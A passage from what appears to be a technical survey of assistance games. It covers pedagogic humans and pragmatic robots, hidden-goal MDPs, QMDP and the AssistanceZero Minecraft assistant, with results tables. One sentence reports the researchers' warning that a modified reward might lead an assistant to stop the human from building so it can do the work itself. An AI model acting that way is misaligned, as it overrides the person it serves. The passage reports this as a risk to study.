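One way out is to look for a human policy and a robot interpretation that already fit each other. The idea comes from research on teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who picks an example d to convey a concept h, and a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help:

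P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. Each line depends on the other, so the calculation starts with a teacher who picks examples at random. It then computes the learner and recomputes the teacher, repeating until nothing changes. The result is a *fixed point*. In one experiment, students had to convey the position of a rectangle by marking points. The model predicts that points inside the rectangle will be in its corners, and after adjusting for area, 87% of them were.

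Jaime Fisac and colleagues adapted this to assistance games in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. Their human is *pedagogic*, meaning that she chooses actions partly for what they tell the robot, and their robot is *pragmatic*, meaning that it interprets her actions accordingly. Unlike Shafto's teacher, she doesn't care about the robot's belief for its own sake. She wants reward, and she teaches only as far as a better-informed robot earns more of it. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the reward the team can expect from state s, with the robot's belief at b, if the two take actions aᴴ and aᴿ. The human sees the robot's action before she commits to hers, and then

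π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ).

Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted Q expected at the next state and new belief b′, where the robot will choose the action that looks best under b′. So Q depends on b′, b′ depends on π_H, and π_H depends on Q. The solver works backwards from the last step and at each step searches for values that satisfy all three relations at once.

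The human can follow this policy only if she knows b. Fisac and colleagues grant that she can't observe it, but assume that she can work it out from the robot's behaviour, and they count her errors in doing so as part of the noise that β describes. This accounts for a person whose guesses about the robot scatter around the truth, but not for one who is consistently wrong, for instance because she assumes the robot has already understood her.

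They tested the method on simulated cooking tasks with spinach, tomatoes and bread. In one, the human wants soup but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, and they make it. A literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, sees exactly the same actions and fails to infer the soup. With four recipes, the teams made the right meal this often:

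| Human's precision | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

A fairly careless pedagogic human does about as well as a flawless literal one. But the experiment involved no real people, and the human and robot in each column were designed to work together, so the table measures how much teaching helps when the robot expects it.

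A game can also have several fixed points. Some differ only in their code, like the two conventions in the lava example, but the block game with β = 1 and b = 0.3 has a pair that also differ in average reward. In one, the robot always answers "side", and the human makes the right move for her goal 88% of the time. A block at the side raises the robot's belief in A to 0.76, and "side" is indeed its best answer. They earn 1.76 on average. In the other, the robot answers "side" with "top" and "top" with "side". The human's move then makes no difference to the reward, so she picks at random and the robot's belief stays at 0.3. The robot's answers are again the best available, but the two earn only 1.4 on average.

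The starting point of the iteration determines which solution it reaches. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) proved in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* that the alternation between teacher and learner converges whenever there are finitely many concepts and examples. One of their examples has the same structure as the block game with equal priors: one message fits both concepts and the other fits only one. After k rounds, the learner who receives the ambiguous message has a confidence of 1 − 1/(2k) in the concept that has no other message. Confidence reaches 95% after ten rounds but never reaches certainty in a finite number of rounds, because this teacher favours good examples only in proportion to the learner's confidence.

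### Four levels

Lazarski and Fisac fix the starting point and stop after four policies. Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, computes each policy for the current move as a response to the one before. To avoid planning over future beliefs, it assumes the robot will know θ for certain after this move. Q\*(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward the team would earn under that assumption. In the block game, no moves remain afterward, so Q\* is the payoff.

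The chain begins with the literal human, who plans as if she had to finish the task alone. With Q₀ as the value of each action on that assumption, her policy is

π₀(aᴴ | s; θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ · Q₀(s, aᴴ; θ)).

The *literal robot* takes her for exactly this person. It updates its belief to b₁(θ | aᴴ) ∝ π₀(aᴴ | s; θ) · b(θ) and responds with some noise of its own, governed by a separate parameter βᴿ:

π₁(aᴿ | aᴴ) ∝ exp(βᴿ · Σ_θ b₁(θ | aᴴ) · Q\*(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

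The pedagogic human predicts the literal robot's response to each of her possible actions and weighs them by the reward that would follow:

π₂(aᴴ; θ) ∝ exp(βᴴ · Σ_aᴿ π₁(aᴿ | aᴴ) · Q\*(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

Finally, the pragmatic robot models her as a pedagogic human. Its belief is b₃(θ | aᴴ) ∝ π₂(aᴴ; θ) · b(θ), and it picks the action that maximises Σ_θ b₃(θ | aᴴ) · Q\*(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Only this last policy runs on the real robot, which simulates the other three.

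Stopping at the literal robot would be cheaper, but there is a limit to what that robot can learn from one move. Suppose an action is among the k best for goal A, working alone, and also among the m best for goal B. As βᴴ grows, the literal human chooses it with probability 1/k if she wants A and 1/m if she wants B. Bayes' rule then gives a belief in A of

(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

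This is below 1 however careful she is, and if k = m the robot learns nothing from the action. In the block game, k = 1 and m = 2. This gives the ceiling 2b/(1 + b) from the first section, and when b is below 1/3, no move by the human leads to A. Nothing she did earlier in the game could have helped, because every way of placing the first block was equivalent, and the second block, which the robot placed, fitted both shapes.

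One more round of reasoning removes the ceiling. Take b = 0.1 and βᴿ = 1, with a literal robot that assumes a flawless literal human. After a block at the side, its belief in A is 0.18. It prefers to answer "top", but because of its noise it answers "side" 22% of the time. After a block on top it is certain of B and makes the wrong reply only 12% of the time. The pedagogic human can therefore expect these rewards:

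| Her move | If she wants A | If she wants B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| side | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If she wants A, a block at the side gives the robot at least a chance of choosing the right reply by mistake. If she wants B, either block fits her goal, but a block on top leaves the robot certain of that goal, so it makes fewer mistakes. As βᴴ goes to infinity, she always starts at the side for A and on top for B. The pragmatic robot expects this, so it becomes certain of her goal from one block and answers "side" to both. The team then earns 2 whatever she wants, and the reasoning has reached the optimal pair after four levels.

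When b is below 1/3, the pair needs the literal robot's noise to avoid getting stuck at the worse of the two fixed points. Without the noise, the human's move would not affect the reward, so the pragmatic robot would learn nothing from it and further rounds would change nothing. When b is above 1/3, even a noise-free literal robot answers "side" with "side", which gives a human who wants B a clear reason to start on top.

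### When one round is exactly optimal

Lazarski and Fisac prove that the pragmatic robot and the pedagogic human form an optimal pair in what they call *action-separable* games. For each goal, take the actions that are best for the pedagogic human, and call them her signals for that goal. A game is action-separable, at a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions:

- No action is a signal for more than one goal.
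- Signalling costs nothing. After any signal, the robot's best reply still brings the team the reward V\*(s; θ) that it would have earned if the robot had known θ from the start.

Each signal corresponds to only one goal, so a robot that sees it knows θ, and the rest of the game is ordinary planning with a known goal. By the second condition, the team then earns V\*. No pair can earn more than a team whose robot knew θ from the start, so this pair is optimal, and since the two share one reward, neither can gain by changing alone. In these games uncertainty does end after one move, though assuming so is usually too optimistic.

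The class is narrow. If every goal needs its own signal, the human must have at least as many actions as goals. The kitchen with six recipes and four actions fails this test, and so does any single block placed in the Minecraft game. The office worker fails both conditions, because she has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and with θ = 0.49 she gives up 0.02 to send her signal. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) had already objected that methods like that of Fisac and colleagues, which it describes as selecting the single best action for each goal, may fail to distinguish every goal. Lazarski and Fisac leave open what to do when one action is the best signal for several goals and so only narrows down the possibilities.

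Checking the conditions is quick. The algorithm computes the literal robot's belief and noisy response for each human action, then the pedagogic human's value for each action under each goal. It then lists the best actions for each goal in turn. If an action is already on another goal's list or can't lead to V\*, the algorithm stops without returning a policy, and the robot needs some other method. Otherwise it returns the code of signals, which determines the robot's replies. This takes time O(|Θ||Aᴴ||Aᴿ|), since each combination of a goal, a human action and a robot action needs a fixed amount of work. The block game has eight such combinations. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so it covers only the reasoning about one move and assumes that the values Q₀ and Q\* are already available for every goal. Lazarski and Fisac compare the total effort to solving the game with a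 known goal.

Adding a fifth or sixth level does not guarantee better results. Milli and Dragan proved that a matched human and robot get at least as much reward as the matched pair one level below, but only if the robot responds optimally at each level and the human does at least as well against the current robot as she would with her previous policy. A noisy human may not meet the second condition. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, analysed a standard model of language in which speakers and listeners reason about each other in the same alternating way. They proved that each round improves a weighted sum of the expected success of communication and the randomness of the speaker's choices. Success alone can fall from one round to the next, and in their simplest setting it falls when the speaker's precision is below a critical value.

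Deeper mutual reasoning may add only a little, even where it helps. In the simulations in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021), the deepest pairs of signaller and receiver outperformed the shallowest by 16% to 25%. Reasoning about the pair's joint reward mattered more, earning up to twice the reward of a model without it at the same depth.

### How precise the human has to be

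The optimality result holds as βᴴ and βᴿ both go to infinity, but for b below 1/3 it also depends on how fast each grows. When the pedagogic human wants B, she starts on top because the literal robot makes fewer mistakes that way. The more reliable she imagines that robot to be, the weaker this reason becomes, and the more precisely she must choose for starting on top to still signal that she wants B.

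Lazarski and Fisac work out the rates. Let p = 2b/(1 + b) be the literal robot's belief in A after a block at the side. It values the reply "side" at 2p and "top" at 2(1 − p), a gap of

κ = 2 − 4p = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b).

For large βᴿ, the literal robot therefore answers "side" with probability about exp(−κβᴿ), and the human's gain from the right signal is about twice that, under either goal. A Boltzmann-rational human responds to this gain multiplied by βᴴ, so βᴴ must grow faster than exp(κβᴿ). The exponent is largest when b is close to 0, which is also when a human who wants A needs the signal most. When b is 1/3 or more, βᴴ doesn't need to grow exponentially. As βᴿ approaches 0, the literal robot replies almost at random whatever the human does, and βᴴ must grow faster than 1/βᴿ.

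For b = 0.1, the formulas give the following values. The last column gives the value of βᴴ above which a block at the side makes the pragmatic robot favour A.

| Literal robot's βᴿ | Gain from starting on top if she wants B | βᴴ required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 650 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 370,000 |

At βᴿ = 10, the human would have to act reliably on a difference of six millionths of a point. The method avoids this by letting the designer choose βᴿ, and Lazarski and Fisac use 1 in their plots. But the designer controls only the robot's simulation. A real person would send the signal for the reason assumed in the model only if she imagined a literal robot with about the right amount of noise, and the actual robot is neither literal nor noisy.

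She could also reach the same behaviour much more easily if she has learned that the actual robot always answers "side". She then loses 2 with the wrong first block under either goal, and a βᴴ of 1.1 would be enough. The extreme demands come from reasoning about the imagined robot, so they matter most in a person's first encounters with the real one.

### How many levels people use

Language experiments give some evidence on whether people reason as deeply as the method requires. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) showed people three figures and asked them to identify one to a partner by sending one of four messages. In the simpler trials, the figure might be a green monster with a red hat, next to a toy robot that also had a red hat. "Red hat" fits both figures and was the only message available for the toy robot, while "green monster" fits only the monster. This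 matches the block game, with the monster as goal B, the toy robot as goal A and "red hat" as the block at the side. Speakers chose the unambiguous message 82% of the time. Franke and Degen estimated that 12% of speakers merely said something true, 84% anticipated a literal listener, as the pedagogic human anticipates a literal robot, and 4% reasoned more deeply. In harder trials, where only the deeper reasoners had grounds for a choice, speakers picked the better message 53% of the time.

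If people placed blocks as they chose messages, q would be about 0.18 instead of one half. A robot that used this value would answer "side" with "side" for any b above 0.15, so a human who wants A could get it from a much wider range of starting beliefs than with the literal robot, though not from all. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the speakers only had to communicate, and the right message raised a literal listener's chance of success from one half to certainty. Someone building a shape may not think of her block as a message, and in the example with b = 0.1 and βᴿ = 1, the better block raises her expected reward only from 1.56 to 1.76.

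People also differ from one another. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) tested 254 people as listeners. Based on their performance, 86 took messages literally, 67 solved only the simpler trials and 101 solved both kinds. Those who scored higher on logical reasoning and on understanding other people's mental states drew more of the inferences. These proportions don't carry over directly to assistance games, because the human there is the speaker, and Franke and Degen found much less variation among speakers. Still, a robot that assumes the same depth of reasoning for every user will be wrong about some of them, which is why Milli and Dragan question whether a pragmatic robot is the safer one to deploy.

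## Treating the human as a fixed part of the environment

The methods so far work out the human's policy along with the robot's. A simpler approach is to settle her policy π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) before any planning starts and keep it the same whatever the robot turns out to do. She then becomes part of the robot's environment, much like the weather. If the robot takes action aᴿ in state s, the probability of the next state s′ is

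P(s′ | s, aᴿ, θ) = Σ_aᴴ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

and each of her actions is an observation that carries information about θ. What remains is an ordinary POMDP with a single decision-maker. Rohin Shah and colleagues proved this equivalence in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting problem an *assistance POMDP*.

The solver uses the fixed policy both for the probabilities in Bayes' rule and to forecast what the human will do next. It looks up her action probabilities instead of computing her Q-values for every candidate plan and deriving the probabilities from them, as the pruned update had to. Averaging over her actions with fixed weights never enlarges errors in the later values, whereas a Boltzmann average can. The robot also has no use for threats like the one in the block game, because a human with a fixed policy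 doesn't change her behavior in response to what might follow. The solver can therefore safely discard replies that are worse under every goal.

The designer can make the human's fixed policy as informative as they like. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) adapts Shah and colleagues' definition to an extreme case, in which the human either does nothing or communicates her entire reward function in a single turn. The assistant has to act sensibly before that turn.

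### Hidden goals

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) makes the human's policy part of the problem definition. Its *hidden-goal MDP* consists of the states, the possible goals, both players' actions, the transitions, the rewards, and the human's policy, which "need not be optimal in any sense". The human and the assistant take turns until they reach the human's goal or run out of time.

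Fern and colleagues proved that even when the human's policy is fixed and the world is deterministic, finding the assistant's best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, the same class as the coordinator's problem. Solving a POMDP with deterministic dynamics is normally only NP-complete, but here the human's randomness makes the problem harder. The proof turns a logical formula into an assistance task. The formula has the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ ...", followed by a list of clauses that must all be true. The human secretly picks one clause as her goal. She and the assistant then take turns setting the variables, she by tossing a coin and the assistant by choice, and they earn a reward of 1 if her clause is true. The assistant can be sure of earning 1 only if the whole formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard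 PSPACE-complete problem.

The human in this proof gives no hint of her goal until it is too late to help her. To exclude such cases, Fern and colleagues define a narrower class, *helper-action MDPs*, in which the human does well on her own, recognises and accepts useful help, and is not hurt by useless help. Before each of her actions, the assistant offers to help with one particular action. If she finds that action acceptable for her goal, she takes it and the pair receives a reward of 1. Otherwise she acts as she would have alone.

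A simple rule works well here. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything she has done, and offers the action that is acceptable under the largest share of the prior probability still on the list. Suppose she declines the offer and does something else. If the offered action was acceptable under at least half of the remaining probability, the assistant can rule out all those goals, since she would have accepted. If it was acceptable under less than half, the action she took must be too, because the assistant offered the most widely acceptable one, and only the goals that fit her action stay on the list. Either way, at least half of the remaining probability goes. After n rejections at most 2⁻ⁿ is left, and this must still include the probability of her true goal g, so

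n ≤ log₂(1 / P(g)).

On average, the number of rejected offers is therefore at most the entropy of the prior. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the human never rejects more than nine offers. Fern and colleagues give an example in which every assistant should expect at least ½ log₂ n rejected offers, where n is the number of goals, so the rule's guarantee is close to the best possible.

If the assistant starts from the wrong prior over goals, the bound on the average rises only by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the wrong prior is from the right one. This holds only if the person behaves as the assistant assumes. If she turns down a good offer out of habit, the assistant rules out her true goal, and nothing she does later can restore it.

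The cost of computing an exactly optimal assistant depends on how predictable she is:

| Human and world | What the assistant optimizes | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any fixed policy, deterministic world | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Accepts useful help, random world | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Accepts useful help, a limited number of acceptable actions, deterministic world | Worst-case number of rejected offers | NP-complete |
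| Accepts useful help, one acceptable action at a time, deterministic world | Worst-case number of rejected offers | Polynomial time |

For practical use, Fern and colleagues went back to the general model and let the assistant learn each user's policy. The assistant starts by assuming that the user would be Boltzmann-rational if she did the task alone. It gives this assumption the weight of a certain number of observed actions, then adds the actions it actually observes. The assistant thus holds her policy fixed only while it plans, and the policy can change from one task to the next.

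They tested this with twelve computer science students, who moved through a 49-cell grid to fetch things such as wood or gold. The students could move only through open doors, and the assistant opened one door before each turn. Compared with the fewest actions possible without help, the two versions of the assistant saved 51% and 55%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Some students kept to a fixed path whichever doors were open, which violates the second condition of the narrower class. But this assistant weighed goals by probability instead of ruling them out, and it still saved about half the actions when people took roundabout routes.

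### Planning as if the goal will soon be known

To choose a door, the assistant used approximations to a rule known as *QMDP*. Let Q_θ(s, aᴿ) be the reward the two can expect if the robot takes action aᴿ now and knows from the next step on that the goal is θ. The robot picks the action with the highest average

Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, aᴿ).

This replaces planning over beliefs with one ordinary planning problem per goal, which the robot can solve in advance. After that, it only needs to update its belief and take a weighted average. Lazarski and Fisac's one-round method extends the same approximation to two players, and the games where it is exact are the action-separable ones.

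In other games the rule is too optimistic, because it lets the robot tailor all its later actions to a goal it may still not know. The block game shows how this affects the robot's questions. Suppose b is one half and a literal human has put her block at the side, so the robot's belief in A is 2/3. The robot can place its own block, wait a turn without penalty, or ask her which shape she wants, for a penalty of 0.1. She will answer truthfully, but she won't move again by herself.

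| Robot's action | Value according to QMDP | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a block at the side | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Wait | 2 | 1.33 |
| Ask | 1.9 | 1.9 |

QMDP calculates the value of asking correctly, but it calculates the value of waiting as if waiting would reveal the goal just as well, so the robot waits. Its belief doesn't change, so it keeps waiting until time runs out and it has to guess. On average it earns 0.57 less than if it had asked. Fern and colleagues observed that their rule often selects doing nothing when the goal is unclear, and suggested a small amount of lookahead as a remedy where asking is possible. In the door game, which had no questions, looking three steps ahead raised the saving with simulated users from 54% to 62%, but also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

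Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) argued in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that this weakness matters little if the human supplies information all the time. They built a system for a robot arm that a person steers with two joysticks while the robot helps her reach an object. It uses QMDP, also called hindsight optimization. She is pushing a joystick at nearly every moment, so the robot rarely needs to ask her questions, which they expected would annoy her.

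Their human model has the Boltzmann form: the probability of a series of joystick inputs falls exponentially with its cost to the user. They assume that she acts "without knowledge of assistance". The robot infers her goal from the joystick inputs alone. If it used the arm's path, it would treat its own help as evidence of her goal, and its confidence in its first guess would keep growing. It plans as if she will let go of the joysticks and leave it to finish alone. That assumption is plainly false, but it limits the human model's effect to the robot's belief about her goal. Javdani and colleagues point out that errors in the model then do less harm.

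Ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a glass using both the new system and an older method that helps only with the most likely goal. They were faster with the new system and needed less input, but they tended to prefer the older method. The average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the older) to 7 (prefer the newer), though with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. One participant who liked the new system let it do most of the work and used the joysticks only to correct it. People who preferred the older method often pushed against the robot. In both cases their inputs depended on what the robot was doing for them, which the model rules out. Javdani and colleagues proposed dropping that assumption in later work by extending the model to a stochastic game in which the human is also a player.

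A longer version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), describes the approximation as switching the order of taking an expectation over goals and choosing the best action. The robot still hedges between goals, even though it never tries to find out which is right. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared QMDP with a robot that draws one goal at random from its belief and pursues it. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, QMDP kept both reachable. But in one problem where the robot had inferred the wrong goals, QMDP failed, while the random method sometimes helped by trying a goal that looked unlikely.

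### What a fixed human policy leaves out

The main drawback of treating the human as fixed is losing the benefit of teaching. In an experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human demonstrates a route across a map with two areas of high reward. An expert goes to the better one, so the robot learns little beyond that area's location. A demonstration meant to teach passes through both areas, and the robot learns much more about the map. The robot assumes the human is an expert, so its model of her is fixed. She can still teach it if she understands how it will interpret her. But the robot doesn't expect to be taught, and a solver that holds her policy fixed can't find the better pair of policies, in which she teaches.

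In the block game, the loss is largest at b = 1/3, where the literal human and a robot that responds perfectly to her earn 1.33 out of a possible 2. The solver treats this as the optimum because it takes her behaviour as given. When b is above 1/3, a real person can notice that the robot always answers "side" and start on top whenever she wants B, which raises the reward to 2. When b is below 1/3, adapting doesn't help, because the robot won't build A whatever she does.

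A fixed human policy can still include reactions to what the robot *does*. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a user with biased beliefs and limited memory. The assistant can suggest an action or remind her of something she saw earlier, and a fixed rule describes how this changes her state of mind and what she does next. The assistant's task is still a single-agent planning problem, with her state of mind as another hidden variable. But the model cannot include her reaction to the robot's *policy*, meaning her response to what she expects it to do in situations that haven't come up yet. If the designer trains a different robot, the simulated human still follows the same rule.

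The policy also has to allow for changes in the human. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people, such as the tea and coffee drinker, who are still learning which of several options they like. In simulations, an assistant that correctly modeled how the person learns helped all four of the imperfect learners it was tested on. An assistant that assumed the person already knew what she wanted and sometimes made mistakes could leave her worse off than no assistant.

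The usual notation π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) restricts the human to using only the current state s and her goal θ. Laidlaw and colleagues adopt this restriction, although the 2016 result on optimal pairs also lets her use the robot's belief. The restriction can limit how much she can tell the robot. Suppose she wants one of four parcels, all equally likely, and makes two button presses, each red or green, before the robot fetches one. The state does not change between presses. If she can keep track of the robot's belief, her first press rules out two parcels and her second identifies the right one, so the robot always succeeds. If she can use only the state and θ, both presses must have the same probabilities. The best code is then "always red" for one parcel, "always green" for another and a coin toss for a third, and the robot fetches the right parcel 62.5% of the time.

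The gap closes if the state records how many times she has pressed, because she can then use a different rule for each press. In the Minecraft game, the blocks already in place show much of what has happened, so the restriction probably makes little difference there. It also matters little for the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, because they don't compute an optimal human. They found that a model with a memory of earlier moves predicted real people better than one without, and used it even though their formal definition excludes such models.

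### How AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the fixed-human approach to a far larger problem. Only the human sees the plan of the house, which is set in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. A correct block adds 1 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1. The houses come from a collection that people built in an earlier study, and the assistant is always tested on houses it has not seen in training.

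None of the methods above can handle this directly. QMDP would need to solve a planning problem for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The bound on rejected offers is also too loose to help. With that many equally likely goals, it allows 1,328 bad offers, while the simulated human needs only 245 place and break actions to build a house alone. But real houses have regularities, such as walls and roofs, that an assistant can learn from examples and use to infer much of a house from a few blocks.

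PPO, the standard algorithm that failed on this task, has to use the same noisy reward to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions. Early in training most of its blocks are wrong, so it learns to place almost none. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for correct block types, it built 7% of the house. They warn that this reward no longer matches the assistance game and could be dangerous, because it might give the assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

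AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search can simulate a move because it knows the rules of the game. An assistant can't do this, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a plan it can't see. Its network therefore has four outputs, or *heads*, which all use the history h of states and actions so far:

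- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each position in the space, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action she might take next.

The goal head makes the huge number of goals manageable by producing 1,100 small distributions over ten block types, one for each position, instead of a probability for every house. These distributions can't express that, say, the roof is either all wood or all stone, but they are enough to estimate the reward for a single block, which depends only on the plan at that position. Once someone places the first piece of wood there, the network can revise its predictions for the rest of the roof.

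Before acting, the assistant runs a series of simulations from the current history. At each point in a simulation it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(h, aᴿ) + c · π(aᴿ | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ)),

where Q is the average result of that action so far, π comes from the policy head, N(h) is the number of earlier choices at this point and N(h, aᴿ) is the number of times it chose this action. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. The search then draws a human action from the human-action head, computes the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. When it reaches a history it hasn't seen before, it takes the value head's estimate for the rest of the game and updates the averages along the path. The assistant finally favours the actions that the search chose most often.

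The search branches on the human's replies and makes new predictions after each one, so unlike QMDP, it can in principle credit an action for the information her reply would provide. But it used only 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in testing, so it can't look far ahead, and most of any such foresight has to come from the value head. The trained assistant did just as well when it skipped the search and followed the policy head directly, so the search mattered mainly for training the network.

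Training alternates between playing and learning. In each of 500 rounds, the assistant plays 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, with a fixed human model as its partner. The network then adjusts to reduce the sum of five terms, each with its own weight:

- the difference between the policy head and the action probabilities from the search
- the squared error of the value head, compared with the reward that actually followed
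- −log of the probability that the goal head gave to the true plan
- the change in the goal head's predictions since the game was played
- −log of the probability that the human-action head gave to her actual action.

The third term replaces Bayes' rule. The simulator labels every history with the true plan, so the predictions that minimize this term on average are the correct posterior probabilities for the training houses and this particular human model. The assistant never receives the formula for the human model's policy, but its beliefs depend on that policy as much as if it had applied Bayes' rule to it. If the person who later uses the assistant places blocks in a different order or for different reasons, the goal head will misinterpret her actions.

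The fourth term keeps the network from overfitting to the houses it encountered most recently. Without this term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap. An assistant with no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing.

### Choosing the human to train with

This requires a human model that can play thousands of games. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes. In half, the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They compared eight models. Two learned to maximize reward by building alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version included some randomness, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three models imitated the recordings: one the solo episodes, one the assisted episodes and one both. The last three used piKL, which starts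 from an imitation model and uses tree search to shift its choices towards higher reward.

They measured accuracy by cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the action a real person took, so lower values are better. The last column shows how much of the house each model completed alone in ten minutes.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built after 10 minutes |
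| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

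If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in machine learning, a score of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about one in seven. For AlphaZero the figure is about one in 940, and for PPO one in 200,000. Guessing at random among 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than chance. A likely reason is that a house can be built in many equally good orders, and a model trained for reward may settle on one of them and give the others almost no probability. The tie between two good first moves in the block game is a much smaller example of the same problem. Later sections return to the problems of Boltzmann models and of agents trained without human data.

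The imitation models predicted single actions best but built too slowly. Their small errors accumulate and lead them into situations that the recordings don't cover. The piKL models were slightly less accurate but built at about the speed of real people. How closely they match that speed depends on a setting that balances imitation against reward. Laidlaw and colleagues picked a value at which the model finished 44% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for people. With a lower value, it finished 60%.

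The piKL human model plans its next moves with a search that assumes the assistant will do nothing, so this part of the model acts as a literal human. Any teaching in the model's behaviour has to come from the imitation part, which could learn it only from nine assisted episodes, all with a human helper.

A good prediction score doesn't guarantee a good assistant, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight, for 100 games per pair. This comes close to measuring misspecification loss directly, because the assistants can be compared with the same human while only the model they trained with changes. The assistants trained with piKL humans did best overall, both in how much of the house was built and in how many actions they saved the human. Those trained with the two reward-maximizing humans did worst. The test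 somewhat favors the imitation-based methods, since six of the eight test humans come from the same 18 recordings. It shows that an assistant can cope with a moderately different simulated human, but real people may differ from all eight.

### Results in simulation and with real people

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model based on all the episodes. They compared the AssistanceZero assistant with two others whose training resembled common ways of training language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a simulated human's next action without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident, much like a code autocomplete tool. The fine-tuned assistant started from the pretrained one and learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings.

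| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human help | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human 27% of her actions, while the others saved her about 2%. But AssistanceZero had an advantage because it was trained with the same human model used in the test, so a fair comparison required real people.

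Sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert who couldn't see the plan, in random order and without being told which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0, give or take 0.3 to 0.5. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. This shows that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human can help real people, even when the simulation was based on recordings of only five people. The expert's higher rating shows that an assistant with the same information could have helped more. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the human model, because the expert may also have been better at planning or known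 more about houses.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. An assistant can learn this from a fixed human model, because the simulated human also breaks blocks that don't belong. The assistant learns to treat a broken block as evidence about the plan, even if the person didn't intend it as a lesson. But each participant built only one house with each assistant, so they had little time to discover such shortcuts and start using them on purpose. If people did, their behaviour would differ increasingly from the model that the assistant learned from.

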